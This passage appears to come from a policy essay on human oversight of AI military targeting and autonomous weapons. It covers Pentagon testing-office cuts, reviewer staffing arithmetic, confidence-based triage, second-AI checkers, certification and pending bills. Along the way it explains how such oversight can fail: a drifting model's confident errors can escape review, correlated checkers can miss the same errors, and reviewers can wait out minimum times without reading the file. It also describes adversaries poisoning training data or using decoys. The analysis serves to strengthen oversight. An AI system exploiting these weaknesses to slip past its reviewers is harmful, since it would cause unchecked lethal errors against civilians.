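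Critics object that combat is too varied for any model to learn. Santoro replies that a situation strange enough to defeat a model trained on extensive data would probably defeat a hurried person too. That seems right for a Patriot crew with seconds to act, but it is less convincing when there is time, because a person who notices something odd can wait and check other sources. Santoro's argument is about operators with no more information than the system has. Petrov, by contrast, could consult ground radars as well as the satellites, and a reviewer planning a strike for next week can check a map.

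A 2025 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* argues that a system outside real-time control can still carry out its user's will. Artillery makes this plausible, since nobody can recall a shell but it is still clear who decided to fire it. However, the gunner chooses where the shell will land, while an autonomous weapon chooses its target after launch, so it carries out the commander's will only if the commander could foresee roughly what it would find and attack.

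### From design to mission

That foresight depends on several kinds of overseer. Designers choose the training data, the threshold for flagging a target and what the operator sees. They also decide whether to require separate commands for readying a launcher and firing it, which Patriot's automatic mode did not do. Testers then find where the system fails, preferably in conditions like those of the coming war.

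Lawyers review the weapon next. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined that treaty but requires similar reviews under its own policy. The lawyers assess whether troops can use the weapon lawfully at all, which does little to settle whether troops may attack a particular truck. They also depend on the testers, because they can't judge whether a weapon distinguishes launchers from builders' trucks without knowing how often it confuses them, and where.

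Finally, a commander can limit a weapon's target types, search area and operating time. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires them to be designed to keep attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and to stop or get an operator's input if they can't. These limits can prevent many mistakes without adding overseers. Suppose one civilian truck that the software would mistake for a launcher appears every hour in each 100 square kilometres. A weapon that searches 400 square kilometres for a day would encounter about 96 such trucks, while one confined to ten square kilometres for two hours would usually encounter none.

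Setting such a limit might take a commander, a lawyer and a software expert an afternoon, which is much less work than reviewing 96 targets. But they need to know how often the misleading trucks appear, which requires test results and someone who knows the local traffic. Estimating how often misleading objects will appear is easy for a ship's gun at sea that fires only at objects moving as fast as a missile, but very hard in a city.

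### The testing office after the cuts

The Pentagon's independent check on testing is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense memo ordering them, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

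The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order cut the posts to 30. They had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and there seems to be no later public count. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. Even so, there are now almost four programmes per civilian post, compared with about two before the cuts.

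Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. One gap was in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that often cuts the link between a drone and its operator. The office's cyber assessment programme fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, while its section for land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five.

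The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. More junior staff took on their duties, which makes it harder for a tester to tell a general that a favoured weapon doesn't work. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding.

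Hegseth has defended taking more risk in buying weapons as a way to reduce risk in combat. The memo projected savings of $300 million a year. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a defect the office missed because of the cuts. But such defects may not appear until a war, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that the cuts are safe.

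The public can also see less of the office's work. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also said the Pentagon was not meeting a new legal duty to request enough money for the office. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. It also reported that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would nonetheless add to the office's work by requiring it to ensure that autonomous and AI systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries".

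### Why a test result doesn't last

A system can pass a fair test and still fail in the next war because that war is fought in a different place. Maven's image software was first trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When analysts tried to use it to track refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine, it helped little until the military added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

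Enemies also change the conditions deliberately. Steckler describes Russian and Ukrainian forces using inflatable weapons, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide a soldier's heat, and reports that China is training troops in "counter-AI warfare". An enemy might also corrupt the training data, so that a model misidentifies certain vehicles from the start. Testers can imitate some of this, but only if they have the time and know the enemy. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade attack drones fairly quickly, and they performed poorly against the heavy jamming in Ukraine because the initial testing had been too limited.

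Software updates can also make a test result out of date. Steckler notes that THAAD, an American missile defence system first fielded in 2008, was still failing tests after software upgrades in 2020. Updates will probably become more frequent. Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which sets procedures for AI-assisted development, took effect in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

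Suppose four testers need two working weeks to examine one new version of one system. Testing 20 high-risk systems that are each updated once a year would then take about four full-time testers. Monthly updates would take 44, almost the entire civilian staff of the operational testing office. The comparison is rough, because the services run most tests themselves and the office mainly supervises them. Automated tests can recheck known faults in minutes, but people would still have to devise tests for faults that nobody has seen, which are the most likely to surprise an analyst.

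Earlier control still needs scarce experts, though far fewer than reviewing every nomination would. A shortage of these experts may also stay hidden until a version of the system fails, whereas analysts would notice a shortage of reviewers every shift.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

A force could save more labour by having software rate its confidence in each nomination and having people review only the low-confidence ones. Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations a day and rates 800 as high-confidence, and that in tests 1 percent of high-confidence nominations and 20 percent of the rest were wrong. If each review takes half an hour, the staffing formula gives 139 reviewers for all 1,000 nominations but only 28 for the 200 low-confidence ones.

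Now the unit moves to a region where builders carry drainage pipes on the kind of truck that the enemy uses for launchers. The software was not trained on trucks carrying pipes, so it labels them as launchers with high confidence. One in ten of its confident nominations is now wrong. In the table, reviewers are assumed to catch nine out of ten of the errors they see.

| Each day | Tested conditions | New region |
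|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations the software is confident about | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong nominations it is unsure about | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that escape if people review everything | About 5 | 12 |
| Errors that escape if people review only the doubtful cases | 12 | 84 |

In the tested conditions, sorting looks worthwhile because it cuts the staff by four-fifths while letting through only about seven more errors a day. In the new region, it lets through 72 more a day. The reviewers would have no warning of this, because they would still receive 200 doubtful nominations a day with the usual share of mistakes.

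The obvious remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the confident nominations too. Reviewing forty a day would take about six more people. They would find about one error every three days in tested conditions and nearly four a day in the new region, so the cell would know within a day or two that something had changed. Santoro wants operators to work this way, watching for signs that a whole system is drifting and stepping in when it does. But the sample would come too late for the trucks the force had already attacked, and someone would need the authority to stop using the software once the errors appeared.

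Sorting cases by how much harm a mistake could do has a similar weakness. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, including lethal targeting, and to notify Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. That is practical for approving a type of use, but for individual targets somebody has to estimate the harm first, usually from the same records everyone else uses. A program that relied on the old entry for the school in Minab would probably have rated a strike there as a low risk to civilians. A safer rule would have a person review every target that has an expired entry or is near a town, whatever the software's estimate.

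### A second AI as checker

A second AI system could check the 800 confident nominations before anyone acts on them. It would help less if it made the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the second system uses separate evidence, such as radar or last month's images, and flags 80 percent of the wrong nominations and 5 percent of the correct ones. In the new region, it would give reviewers 100 more cases a day and reduce undetected errors from 84 to about 26. The extra cases would require 14 more reviewers, for a total of 42, which is less than a third of the 139 needed to review everything.

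If the checker were trained on the same pictures as the system it checks, it might flag only 10 percent of the wrong nominations, and about 77 errors would still get through. It could also make matters worse, because an analyst may take agreement between the two systems as confirmation. Buying the checker from another company would help only if that company used different data, and a tester would have to measure how often the two systems fail together.

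A program that checks the first system is best at tedious comparisons, like the ones that could have revealed the school in Minab. When the two disagree, a person has to decide which is right, and that case is likely to be harder than the average nomination and may take more than half an hour. Even when they agree on what a building is, people would still have to decide whether to bomb it and how much civilian harm to accept.

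### Certifying systems and crews

A military can refuse to use a system until it has enough people to oversee it, instead of reducing the number needed. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The company would have to provide a "model card" listing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the system, its known faults, and unsuitable uses.

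In the new region, a commander who saw "not tested on building traffic" on the card would have known to keep reviewing everything. The card would also give an analyst some of the knowledge missing from a general AI course. But a certificate issued before the contract describes a version that the unit may never use, so the company would need to update the card with each release, and testers would have to check it.

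Certifying the system also doesn't show whether a particular crew can use it. A service could examine each targeting cell before deployment, as the Navy examines a crew before the crew starts a new reactor, using an exercise that includes some of the faults on the card. The cell's certificate should lapse when it loses too many people, changes region or receives a substantially different version of the system. Extending the training rules in the Pentagon's directive to analysts who use planning software would probably improve oversight more than tightening them for weapons that few units have.

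Crews sometimes impose such limits themselves. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler. Steckler treats this as a sign that a lack of doctrine and training erodes trust. The decision was also sensible, because the crew had no time to learn a new system's faults while under attack.

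### Minimum times

ARI's five-second minimum between a machine's recommendation and a lethal attack rests on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. In less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal picture of what is happening. Their understanding keeps improving after that, but more slowly after about seven seconds. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot wait would be exempt.

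ARI calls the delay necessary but insufficient. It barely limits targeting software, because one person spending five seconds on each of 5,000 nominations would finish in just under seven hours. The five-second figure also comes from tasks where the relevant facts are visible, whereas the age of a radio intercept is not.

A longer minimum review time for planned strikes, perhaps ten minutes for a familiar type of target and half an hour for a building in a town, would cause little difficulty where the target can't move. Reviewers could still open the file and wait out the minimum without reading it, so a service would need to plant errors in exercises to see whether reviewers catch them, as well as record review times.

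### Caps tied to qualified staff

A cap on nominations should depend on how many analysts hold a current certificate. If each review takes half an hour, 30 analysts can review 360 nominations in a six-hour day. If only ten had learned the new version after a software update, the cap would fall to 120. The commander would then have a reason to train the other 20, or to keep the old version until they were ready.

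The cap should be based on the overseers in shortest supply. If the same headquarters had one commander with time for 120 decisions a day, adding analysts would not raise the cap. Headquarters would also be tempted to certify people too easily or shorten reviews, so people outside the unit should examine the overseers and set the minimum review time.

None of the main bills in Congress seems to contain such a cap. The U.S. House bill *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would make force involving these systems "subject to human command responsibility", but a commander could accept that responsibility for any number of strikes. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, 2026), but an approval given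 in 20 seconds might well count. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act concentrates on earlier control, with design standards and testing requirements (The Debrief, *We Must Act Now*).

The Senate committee's draft has more practical detail. It would require ways to intervene in or shut down a system, manual control if something fails, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could give testers and reviewers feedback they rarely get in war. But the Arms Control Association notes that the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the number of systems could grow faster than the number of people who can oversee them.

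### Whether limits would survive a war

Most of the proposed bills would not prohibit military use of AI, though Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has suggested that the legislation would "prohibit" it. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called that misleading. Gillibrand's bill would generally ban fully autonomous weapons but allow semi-autonomous missile defence. A June coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) said that its proposals would restrict only the decision to take a life and otherwise leave commanders free to fight as the mission demands.

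That answers the charge of prohibition better than it answers the worry about speed. Steckler points out that when a country is fighting for survival, fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. Peacetime testing can be slow. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew about a year after its 2012 contract, but the Pentagon did not clear it for operations until 2019. A country that tested at that pace during an invasion could lose the war before the tests ended.

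Ukraine, which cannot risk delay, has cut its testing and approval of uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. Asked about weapons that fail at the front, one Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works because the drones are cheap and people still fly them; Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Ukraine's experience supports testing simple weapons quickly, but not removing people from decisions that a faulty system could get wrong a thousand times in a day.

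Rivals may still accept fewer limits, but they will then have more systems that fail in ways their own troops don't understand, and an opponent can exploit those failures with decoys. According to NOTUS, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend". A commander without that confidence will either leave the system off or risk using it. Better testing would therefore be a military advantage as well as a restraint.

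The harder problem is that commanders can waive limits. Some have a good reason, such as an incoming salvo of missiles. But senior officers reportedly bypassed warnings about expired data at the start of the war with Iran, even though the United States had chosen the date. A waiver would be harder to abuse if it expired after a day, named the officer who signed it, and applied only to defence or to mobile launchers about to fire. Other targets on the list, mostly buildings, would wait for a qualified reviewer.
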